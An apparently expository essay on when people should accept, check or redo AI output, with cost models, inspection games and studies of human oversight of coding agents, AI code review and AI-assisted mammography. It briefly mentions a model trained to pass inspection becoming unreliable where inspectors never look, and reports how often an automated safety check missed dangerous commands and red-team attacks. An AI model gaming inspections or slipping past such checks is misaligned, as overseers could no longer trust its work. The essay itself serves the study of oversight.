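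A traveller can use the same approach with a chatbot. Asking "So I can just fly to Chile without a visa?" invites it to repeat its first answer, while asking which nationalities need a visa for Chile could reveal a contradiction. She doesn't have to feel distrustful to ask the second question, so a designer could suggest it to everyone.

Distrust has drawbacks as well. In the first experiment of *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making*, by Schul and Peri (2015), people who expected a source of information to try to harm them made more accurate decisions than people who expected it to help, but they were also more inclined to make no decision at all. Making no decision is fine for someone considering a doubtful investment, but a nurse has to do something about an alarm.

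In the second experiment, people who had just recalled an experience of distrust were more willing to take advice than people who had recalled an experience of trust. Perhaps recalling distrust makes people doubt their own judgment as well as other people's. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that making users wary will make them rely less on an AI.

When a chatbot is simply mistaken, a routine such as checking the official website works well against its errors, because nobody is trying to defeat the check. General suspicion is more useful when somebody gains from misleading the user, for instance when someone has paid for the chatbot to recommend a hotel. Even then, suspicion helps only if it leads the user to better evidence.

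### How people choose between AI advisers

People who can choose between several AIs need some rule for choosing. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied one that people seem to use, which is to prefer an adviser that shares their values. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. For a person who valued family above achievement, they might have argued as follows:

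- Keep the family time, because being present matters to your children.
- Keep the family time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money will help you care for your children.

Participants picked the third kind of adviser, which shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30% of the time. This is some evidence against the idea that people only want an AI to agree with them, though the lead was modest. Park and colleagues also inferred from the questionnaire which decision was the "opposite" one. A participant who valued family might still have wanted the promotion, and some may have chosen that adviser because it told them what they hoped to hear.

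The preference weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, and many wanted no adviser at all. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when the AI would act on their behalf. This caution is sensible, because someone who only asks for advice can still reject it. The tasks were hypothetical, however, so we don't know how many of these people would turn down a real agent that could handle their email.

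Shared values can be a good cue for trusting advice on a dilemma about work and family, where the user wants help applying her own priorities, but they are a bad cue for trusting factual claims. A chatbot that has learned how much a user cares about her children can mention them in every answer without being any more accurate about vaccines. Sperber and colleagues point out that benevolence and competence are separate. When a speaker can adapt to each listener, sounding as if it shares the listener's values is evidence of neither.

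### Better rules

The simplest improvement is to use narrower categories. "This model is reliable for currency conversions" is a better rule than "AI is reliable", and "accept visa answers only with a link to the government's page" would have served Pollard better than either. Categories should be narrowest where mistakes are most serious, so a traveller needs a separate rule for border requirements but not for restaurants or museums.

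Categories can also be too narrow. Ines, the accountant, found one mistake in 200 of her chatbot's tax answers. If she had divided those checks evenly among 20 areas of tax law, she would have had only 10 for each. In an area where the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, it would pass all 10 checks about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so she could easily have approved a risky area. Splitting one broad rule into 20 narrow ones can capture real differences between areas, but it leaves very little evidence for each rule, which is the trade-off between bias and variance again.

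Pooling experience makes narrow rules more practical. If 100 accountants each made 10 checks in every area, together they would have 1,000 results per area. Goldman thinks past track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. An AI's record is in some ways easier to compile than a person's, since testers can give the same model thousands of questions in a day. The record should name the exact version of the model and the kind of question, and it should come from someone who doesn't profit from a good result. A developer who knows the test questions can train a model to answer them correctly, so testers have to keep replacing them.

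Spot checks protect users when a published record is missing or out of date. Ines could check a few answers a month, and more after the model or the tax law changes. The right number depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. She should pick at least some answers at random, because checking only the ones that look odd won't show her how often the fluent ones are wrong.

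## A model of delegation: accept, check or do the work oneself

Checking an answer takes time, so Ines has to decide which ones are worth checking. Anyone who can accept an AI's output, check it, or do the work without the AI faces a similar decision. Earlier research covers parts of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues treated reliance as a trade-off between effort and benefit. Engineers have studied how often an operator should look at a reliable machine. Other researchers have studied how trust should match a machine's abilities and how well people know their own. The model below combines this research, and both the combination and the worked examples are our own.

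### What each option costs

Suppose Marta sells ceramics abroad and has an AI fill in her customs forms. Four quantities matter at first:

- *p*, the chance that the AI gets a form right
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches, such as a fine
- *c*, the cost of checking a form
- *d*, the chance that a check catches an error if there is one.

If Marta accepts a form unread, she loses *L* whenever it is wrong, which costs her (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If she checks it, she pays *c* every time and still loses *L* when she misses an error, so her average cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is therefore cheaper than accepting when

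(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Marta could also fill in the form herself. If that takes time worth *w* and she gets it right with probability *s*, her average loss, including the time, is *w* + (1 − *s*)*L*.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $100, and a check takes $2 worth of her time and catches 60% of errors. Doing a form herself takes $10 worth of her time, and she gets 98% of them right.

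| AI is right | Accept | Check | Do it herself | Cheapest option | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $30.00 | $14.00 | $12.00 | Do it herself | 2% |
| 80% | $20.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 | Check | 8% |
| 95% | $5.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 | Check | 2% |
| 97% | $3.00 | $3.20 | $12.00 | Accept | 3% |
| 99% | $1.00 | $2.40 | $12.00 | Accept | 1% |

Marta should do the forms herself if the AI is right less than 75% of the time, check the AI's forms if it is right between 75% and about 96.7% of the time (1 − *c*/*dL*), and accept them unread if it is right more often than that.

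The same formula applies to Pollard. Suppose missing his conference cost $2,000, and looking at the official page would have taken $2 worth of time and caught 95% of errors. Then he should have checked unless ChatGPT was right about visas more than 99.9% of the time. If finding the right page had taken half an hour, worth $30, the threshold would have been about 98.4%.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of people's preferences about AI agents, points out that delegation may reduce the value people get from an activity even when the task succeeds. For someone who loves planning trips, *w*, the cost of doing the task oneself, could therefore be negative.

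The model leaves out false alarms. If Marta spoiled one good form in 100 by "correcting" it, and each spoiled form cost $100, checking a 95% accurate AI would cost $4.95 a form, hardly less than accepting everything. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs probably caused false alarms too, since people seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

### Why a better AI can let more errors through

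When the AI's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, it makes fewer errors, but more of them reach the customs office. At 95%, the AI gets five forms in 100 wrong and Marta catches three of them, so two get through. At 97%, it gets only three wrong, but she no longer checks, so all three get through. Her total cost still falls from $4 to $3 a form, because she saves $2 in time and pays only $1 more in fines.

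When the AI's accuracy passes 96.7%, she stops checking, and the errors that get through jump from about 1.3 to about 3.3 per 100 forms. Its accuracy would have to reach about 98.7% before errors fell back to about 1.3 per 100.

If $100 covers everything that an error costs anyone, Marta's total costs show that she adjusted sensibly to a better tool. Someone who looked only at her errors would conclude that she had become careless.

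### How often to look at a reliable machine

Engineers had much the same argument about operators of automated machinery. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground without the crew intervening. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling such behaviour complacent, as people often do, blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

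Moray and Inagaki thought researchers should first work out how often an operator ought to look at a machine. Operators are complacent only if they look less often than that. Even operators who look as often as they should will miss some failures, because they have other things to watch.

One standard for how often to check comes from signal processing, as Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*. To follow a changing signal, one has to sample it more than twice during its fastest cycle. If a gauge's fastest cycle takes ten minutes, an operator should read it more than once every five minutes.

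That standard depends on how quickly things change, while Marta's depends on how often the AI fails. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* even concludes that the best strategy in a flight simulation with one automated task doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. This conflicts with Marta's rule, but the situations differ, because a pilot may need to notice trouble soon after it starts, even if trouble is rare, whereas a customs form stays the same until someone reads it.

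Attitudes are a poor guide to who is complacent. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of failures in automation whose reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

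Limited attention could also leave sensible people unprepared for a rare failure. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, ask why so many people were unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their model, people who can process only a limited amount of information tend to be unprepared for an event if it is unlikely, if the right response to it is unrelated to the right response in normal times, and if each person gains by acting as others do. The first two conditions fit Marta well, since she learns nothing about repairing bad forms by accepting good ones.

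### Calibrated trust

Marta doesn't know *p* and has to act on her estimate of it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short.

In the model, poor calibration does harm only if it leads to the wrong choice. If Marta thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and the true figure is 95%, she still makes the right choice, which is to check. If she thinks it is right 98% of the time and the true figure is 93%, she accepts everything and loses $7.00 a form instead of the $4.80 she would lose by checking. The opposite mistake, believing 93% when the truth is 98%, costs her $0.80 a form in needless checks. If an error cost $5 instead of $100, checking would not be worth $2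 in any of these cases, and none of these mistakes would matter.

Lee and See also distinguish resolution from specificity. Someone with poor resolution adjusts her trust only slightly when a machine's ability changes a lot. Someone with high specificity trusts different parts of a machine to different degrees, or changes her trust as circumstances change. Suppose Marta's AI gets 99% of ordinary forms right but only 85% of forms for antiques, which make up one in seven forms. If she knew only its overall accuracy of 97%, she would accept every form, at an average cost of $3 each. If she checked only the forms for antiques, the average cost would fall to $2.

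Calibrated trust doesn't mean relying on an AI in proportion to its accuracy. Ben's AI was right 80% of the time, and he followed its advice in about 80% of cases, but he got fewer right answers than Carla, who followed all the advice. Yet according to Mikhaylova and colleagues, researchers widely accept that people should follow an AI's advice about as often as it is right.

### Knowing one's own abilities

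To decide whether to do a task herself, Marta also needs to know how often she would get it right. People seem to judge this badly. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people and an AI classified images and could pass an image to the other. The AI was better than the people. Even so, the combined results were better than the AI's alone when it could pass images to people, even if those people weren't very good at the task. People did not benefit from being able to pass images to the AI.

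An earlier version of the paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the set-up. In its two main experiments, 902 participants saw pictures of everyday objects and animals and chose among ten possible labels for each, with examples of every label. The AI gave each label a score that can be read as the label's chance of being correct, so the scores are a natural basis for delegating the doubtful pictures.

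Fügener and colleagues taught some people a simple rule: classify an image if certain, and otherwise delegate it to the AI. The rule requires no knowledge of the AI, because handing over a task one would have got wrong can't make the result worse. People applied it consistently, but it improved their results only slightly. The researchers attribute this to people's poor ability to judge what they know, called metaknowledge. They found little sign that people disliked using the AI.

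An invented example shows how much metaknowledge can matter. Nadia can correctly classify 70 of 100 images, and an AI gets 75% right whichever images it receives. If she knows exactly which 70 she can do, she keeps those and gives the AI the other 30, and about 92 are classified correctly. If her feeling of certainty has nothing to do with whether she is right, she keeps 70 more or less at random, and the total is about 71, less than the 75 she would get by giving the AI everything.

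This complicates the advice to trust one's own judgment over a doubtful AI. Farid gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one, but someone with poor metaknowledge will defend wrong answers as firmly as right ones. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people who work with AI agents, concludes that a capable AI and well-informed users are not enough for good delegation, which must also allow for people's uncertainty and biases.

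### When the checker bears only part of the loss

Marta pays her own fines, but many people who check an AI's work would lose little if they missed an error. Suppose she hires Omar to handle the forms. Checking takes $2 worth of his effort. An uncaught error costs the business $100 but costs Omar only $25, in lost bonuses and embarrassment.

Omar will check only if the AI is right less than about 86.7% of the time, but checking is worthwhile for the business as long as it is right less than about 96.7% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting a form costs Omar $2.50 on average and checking it costs him $3.00, so he accepts. Accepting would cost the business as a whole an average of $10 a form, compared with $6 for checking, counting his effort at the same $2.

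Marta could change this by making Omar bear more of the loss, paying him for the time he spends checking, or giving him a tool that makes checking quicker, but not by telling him to think harder. If she made him bear more than the full loss, he would check forms that weren't worth checking or refuse to use the AI at all.

People may even delegate in order to shift the blame. Irlenbusch notes that some people strategically delegate responsibility to an AI. If Omar can blame the computer, his share of the loss falls further and he has even less reason to check.

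### Learning from rare failures

An AI's exact error rate is harder to learn when its errors are rare. Marta can stop checking if the error rate is below 3.3%. To be 95% confident that it is, she would need to see 89 correct forms in a row, if her checks caught every error. Because she notices only 60% of errors, she would need 149 forms in a row in which she found none. Pollard, who required a much lower error rate, would have needed nearly 3,000 correct answers about visas.

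Few people keep count that long, so they are likely to stop checking too early or too late. If Marta stops too early, she may not find out for some time, because customs officers don't open every parcel. The AI could also get worse after an update. Checking a form therefore also helps her decide how to treat later ones, a benefit the simple formula leaves out. This is a reason to keep checking a few forms even when the errors she is likely to catch don't quite justify it.

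### When checking changes how often the AI is wrong

So far, *p* has been a fact about the AI that Marta can only estimate, but it may also depend on what she does. Suppose she buys the forms from a supplier, who can run either a good model that makes no errors or a cheap one that gets every form wrong. The cheap model saves him $3 a form, but he loses $50 of future business for every error Marta catches.

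The supplier will use the cheap model if Marta never checks and the good one if she checks every form, but if he always uses the good one, she has no errors to find and is tempted to stop checking. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its Nash equilibrium, both choose at random. The supplier uses the cheap model for 3.3% of forms, which leaves Marta indifferent between checking and accepting. She checks 10% of forms, which leaves him indifferent between the two models, because a form from the cheap model then costs him 0.10 × 0.6 × $50 = $3 on average. Fines and checks cost Marta about $3.33 per form.

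She can do much better if she announces that she will check 11% of forms and the supplier believes her. His best choice is then to use the good model every time, and she spends an average of 22 cents a form. She has to choose the forms at random, because a supplier who knew which ones she would read could use the good model for those and the cheap one for the rest.

These checks are worth doing because they prevent errors. But they would never find any, so a manager who judged them by the errors they caught would probably abolish them.

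Random checks can also help when nobody is trying to cheat, since a developer who rewards a model for passing inspection may make it unreliable on pages that inspectors never read. But if the AI's errors don't depend on who is checking, random checks are useful only for estimating *p*, and people should otherwise check where errors are most likely or would do the most harm.

### Where the theories of judgment fit

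People use source rules to estimate *p*. Someone who believes "if ChatGPT says so, it is correct" treats *p* as very close to 1, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the cues behind the rule. Kruglanski's processing potential affects *c* and *d*. When Marta is tired late in the evening, a check might take $3 worth of effort and catch only 40% of errors. Checking would then not be worthwhile if the AI is right more than 92.5% of the time. Accepting answers at this lower standard would be a reasonable response to being tired, though resting first might be better.

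Deliberation is one way to spend *c*. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes a framework called resource rationality, in which good thinkers balance the accuracy of a decision against the time and effort it takes. How much deliberation helps depends on *d*, which is high for someone who can do the algebra in the bat-and-ball puzzle but was close to zero for Pollard, who had no relevant facts to think about.

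Gigerenzer would judge a habit by its results, which in the model means its average cost.

The model describes someone choosing whether to check, but a person who feels sure of a fluent answer may never consider it. This is the model's weakest point and where dual-process theory is most useful, because default intervention explains how that can happen. We still need *p*, *L*, *c* and *d* to determine whether checking would have been worthwhile.

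### Do people calculate like this?

The model can serve as a standard even though almost nobody multiplies probabilities before accepting a chatbot's answer. Similarly, an engineer can calculate how often an operator should look at a gauge without assuming that operators do the calculation. People may also learn nearly as good a policy by trial and error. Rieskamp and Otto's participants learned which strategy worked best without having to understand why, though they had far better feedback than most users of AI.

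The model also helps explain why people in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed wrong answers they could have checked in seconds. In the third experiment, some participants stood to win 20 cents for a correct answer. If they thought the chatbot was right 95% of the time, even a perfect check was worth only one cent, leaving aside the lottery. That is the pay for three seconds of work at $12 an hour. If feedback convinced them that the chatbot was right only half the time, the same check was worth ten cents, or 30 seconds of work. This fits the finding that participants with both money and feedback rejected more wrong advice, and it suggests that feedback may have mattered more than money.

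However, that explanation relies on guesses about what participants believed and how they valued their time. With four quantities to guess, a theorist could make almost any behaviour look sensible. To test the model, researchers would have to measure or set the quantities and then predict who checks.

### Overreliance as base-rate neglect

Mikhaylova and colleagues see overreliance as a reasoning error instead of a choice about effort. They model it as base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is the AI's suggestion that it is true, Bayes' rule gives

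*P*(*H* | *E*) = recall × *P*(*H*) / [recall × *P*(*H*) + FPR × *P*(not *H*)]

Recall is the share of true cases that the AI flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags. On their account, people overrely when they ignore *P*(*H*), the probability of *H* before the AI gave its suggestion.

Suppose Marta also uses an AI to spot orders made with stolen cards. One order in 100 is fraudulent. The AI flags 90% of the fraudulent orders and 5% of the honest ones.

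| Out of 10,000 orders | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The AI is right about 95% of all orders, but only about 15% of the flagged orders are fraudulent. If Marta cancels every flagged order because "the AI is 95% accurate", she will cancel 495 honest customers' orders to stop 90 fraudulent ones.

Base-rate neglect is a serious error, but the model can treat it as a wrong estimate of *p*. Here *p* is the chance that this particular output is right, given everything Marta knows, and her AI's overall accuracy can be a very poor estimate of it. If each mistake costs her $100 and her checks are as good as before, she should check every flagged order and none of the others.

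Base-rate neglect also doesn't explain every case of overreliance. Pollard probably had no base rate to neglect. Omar could know every probability exactly and still accept bad forms, because others bear most of the damage. Someone who accepts an AI's suggestion may have weighed the other evidence and found it weak.

Mikhaylova and colleagues' approach does have an advantage when nobody can tell whether a decision was right, as is often true of hiring, because a researcher can still ask whether the decision maker took the base rate into account. They propose an interface that asks the user for a prediction and its probability, then shows the AI's suggestion with its recall and false positive rate, and then calculates the combined probability. The user can move a slider to see how much her starting estimate affects the result. This might help Marta with stolen cards, though only if she has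 a reasonable idea of how common they are. It would also make every decision slower, so it has to pass the same test as any other check.

### Does trust rule out checking?

Some philosophers would say that Marta doesn't trust an AI whose work she checks. Nguyen, for example, thinks that trusting something means not questioning it. If so, a model of when people should check an AI's work can't be a model of trust.

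The model describes reliance, so it doesn't have to meet Nguyen's definition of trust. A common definition of trust is also less strict. Lee and See quote Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". A person can meet that definition and still check occasionally. Lee and See write that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, which in the model means that *c* is very high.

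The philosophers' point applies more strongly between people. An employee who learns that her manager rereads all her emails may resent it and work less carefully, so the manager's checks could lower *p*. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot has no working relationship to spoil, so checking an AI is easier to justify than checking a colleague.

Nguyen is also right that not having to wonder is valuable in itself. If Marta stopped to decide whether to check each form, she would use up much of the time she hoped to save. She can avoid most of this by setting a policy in advance, such as checking all the antiques and one in 20 ordinary forms, chosen by a computer. She can then accept the remaining forms without deliberating until a check turns up an error or the AI changes.

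## What the model predicts for human oversight of AI

Marta checks her own AI's forms, but many people check an AI's work on behalf of others. Programmers approve code that AI agents write, and radiologists read scans that software has already scored. Like Marta, these overseers must weigh the time and effort a check takes against the loss it is likely to prevent. The model often predicts different behavior from them than we would expect if people missed an AI's errors mainly because they didn't stop to think.

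### Experienced users check less, but not everywhere

As an AI proves reliable, checking its work prevents less harm but takes just as much effort, so the model predicts that people will check less. It also predicts that they will keep checking where a mistake would do a lot of harm or where checking is easy. The simple dual-process account also predicts less checking, since people have little reason to deliberate about a familiar tool, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would stay careful in some cases and not others.

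Concern about this decline dates back to at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because operators' abilities fade. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield cite her argument in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data on users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which at the time asked them by default to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

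Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The dual-process model can explain the change, since watching for trouble takes less effort than approving hundreds of commands. But not every interruption is a check on the agent's work. Users made 17% of their interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions must also have liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

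Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This difference fits the model, because a mistake in a plan can spoil all the work that follows, while most single commands are routine. The four engineers whom Catalan and colleagues watched also put most of their effort into planning. A dual-process theorist could reply that people deliberate over plans because each one is new. Some users may also have rejected a sound plan because they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

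The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 in 100 commands are safe, someone who reads every command carefully will approve 97 of them. To learn whether people notice the dangerous commands, a researcher has to know which commands are dangerous.

### Rare errors and planted ones

Anthropic tested how often 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the ordinary permission requests with a clearly dangerous command that would not have run even if approved. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

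The simple dual-process account explains this result well. Testers had got used to clicking "approve", and a warning to read each request carefully might have helped. But the dangerous command was also very rare, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people tend to miss rare targets in visual searches even when they are paying attention.

If the same is true of an AI's errors, rarity makes a check less valuable both because there are fewer errors to find and because *d*, the chance of catching one, is lower. Suppose an error costs $1,000, a check costs $2 and the AI is right 99.5% of the time. If a check catches 60% of errors, it prevents an average loss of $3, which is more than it costs. If the overseer has become so used to correct output that she catches only 30%, the check prevents an average loss of $1.50 and is no longer worth doing.

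Unlike a warning, planted test errors make overseers encounter errors more often, and immediate feedback shows them what they missed. Airports use this method with baggage screeners, whose software adds pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images. Marta could slip 20 faulty forms a month into the pile that Omar reviews, tell him which ones he missed, and remove all 20 before anything reaches customs.

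The planted forms would also help Marta estimate *d*, which would be hard to learn otherwise. If Omar catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, he probably catches about 60% of real ones. If he also finds 6 real errors that month, there were probably about 10, so he missed about 4. One month's estimate would be rough, since someone who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true rate between about 36% and 81%. It would also be misleading if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

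Anthropic's experiment can't show whether planted errors work better than warnings, because each tester encountered only one dangerous command. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so the model would predict little checking anyway. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they were offered money and feedback, but their chatbot was wrong half the time, so the study didn't test rare errors.

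A better trial would give one group of overseers a warning, give another planted errors with feedback, and give a third neither. Some weeks later, the researchers would count how many rare errors each group caught. If the warned group spent as long on each check as the feedback group but caught fewer errors, lack of deliberation couldn't be the whole problem.

Anthropic used its results to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The figures suggest that combining a person with the check would not do much better, since the check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Anthropic was testing its own product on commands that it describes as clearly dangerous, so the check may do worse on subtler ones. When the safety company Apollo Research tested the check with attacks meant to find its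 weaknesses, the check missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic had improved it.

### When AI writes more than people can review

If an AI triples the amount of work to review, each hour a reviewer spends on one item leaves less time for the rest, so *c* rises in the model. Reviewers should then look less closely, or their employer should give some of the reviewing to something cheaper. The simple dual-process account also predicts that hurried reviewers will approve more mistakes. Its remedy is to slow them down, but a reviewer who spends twice as long on each item gets through half as many.

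*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the product. The average active developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company also had more developers by then, so its total output grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

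| Share of all code changes | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company was now producing about 310 changes for every 100 it had produced before. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99.

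The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for careful work, though habit could produce the same pattern.

It is less clear whether the reduced human review did harm. Developers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, they were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught as much as people had, or human reviews had never caught much; in either case, cutting human review would have been sensible.

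However, developers can only revert a faulty change if someone has noticed the fault. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and its developers notice and revert 40 of the faulty ones. Later it makes 3,000 changes, 300 of them faulty, and with less review its developers notice and revert only 120. The revert rate is 4% both times, but the number of unnoticed faults has risen from 10 to 180.

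Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. A security hole may stay hidden until an attacker finds it. Reverts per developer rose by about 40%, but changes rose faster, so the share of changes that were reverted fell. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain.

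The company could have experienced engineers examine a random sample of the changes that no person reviewed. If the engineers found few serious faults, the company could keep leaving such changes to automated review with more confidence.

Open-source projects, where volunteers often review each other's code, show a similar lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted AI-assisted changes received no review or comment from anyone other than the contributor. Projects also accepted AI-assisted changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. This fits the model poorly, because a project usually knows less about outsiders' work and so should check it more, unless the changes are smaller or safer.

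### Two readers for the riskiest scans

Under the model, checkers who can't examine everything closely should concentrate on items where a check prevents the most loss. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did this by using an AI to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. Two radiologists normally read every scan in European screening programmes. Under the simple dual-process account, more deliberation catches more errors, so giving most scans only one reading should miss more cancers.

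The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists read the scan before turning on the marks, much as in the cognitive forcing design that makes people answer before seeing the AI's answer.

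In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report the results for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

| AI's risk score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

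At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading the lowest-scoring scans for each cancer they found. For scans with a score of 10, they spent just over half an hour per cancer, even with two readers. A second reading of the low-scoring scans would have taken a lot of time and found very few additional cancers.

In the full trial, radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings but found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

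In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next screening or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI-supported screening led to many more of these cancers. Of all the cancers, including these later diagnoses, screening detected 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

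The two groups were almost the same size and should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 65 more in the AI group over the whole period (420 against 355). Many of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without the AI. Finding them could save lives through earlier treatment, or lead to treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. There is some reason for optimism, since Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue.

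Radiologists did less work because they read fewer scans twice, but that can't explain why they found more cancers. The scores and marks presumably helped them find more. In the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, programmes that used AI to sort scans detected about as many cancers as usual (a ratio of 1.02) and called 11% fewer women back for further tests. So the saving in work seems easier to repeat than the large increase in detection.

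The radiologists often overruled the AI. They were told to call back women with scores in the top 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Unnecessary call-backs were no more common than in the other group, so the radiologists seem to have overruled the AI with some skill.

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to influence the radiologists. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. "If the AI gives a low score, cancer is unlikely" is a source rule, and it suited this environment because the score was a very informative cue. But Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much once studies show it is safe, as the model would also predict. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the trial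 took place in one country with one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

People who use AI agents don't always put their attention where mistakes would matter most. Anthropic estimates that people have some involvement in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The model can explain this because complex work takes more time to check. But it could also have explained the opposite pattern, because mistakes in complex work do more harm. To get a prediction from the model, researchers would have to measure both the time and the harm.

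### Who pays when the overseer misses an error?

An overseer who bears only part of the loss will check too little, as Omar did. If overseers checked too little mainly because they didn't deliberate enough, teaching them about automation bias and reminding them to think should solve the problem.

The European Union's AI Act includes something close to this remedy. Under Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, overseers should be aware of automation bias. The article also requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their capabilities and limits, though Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify well how much overseers must understand.

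Understanding an AI's limits could help Omar pick out the forms it is most likely to get wrong, such as those for antiques. Knowing about automation bias might make him trust the AI less. But if he already judges its accuracy correctly, checking still isn't worth the effort, so awareness alone gives him no reason to start.

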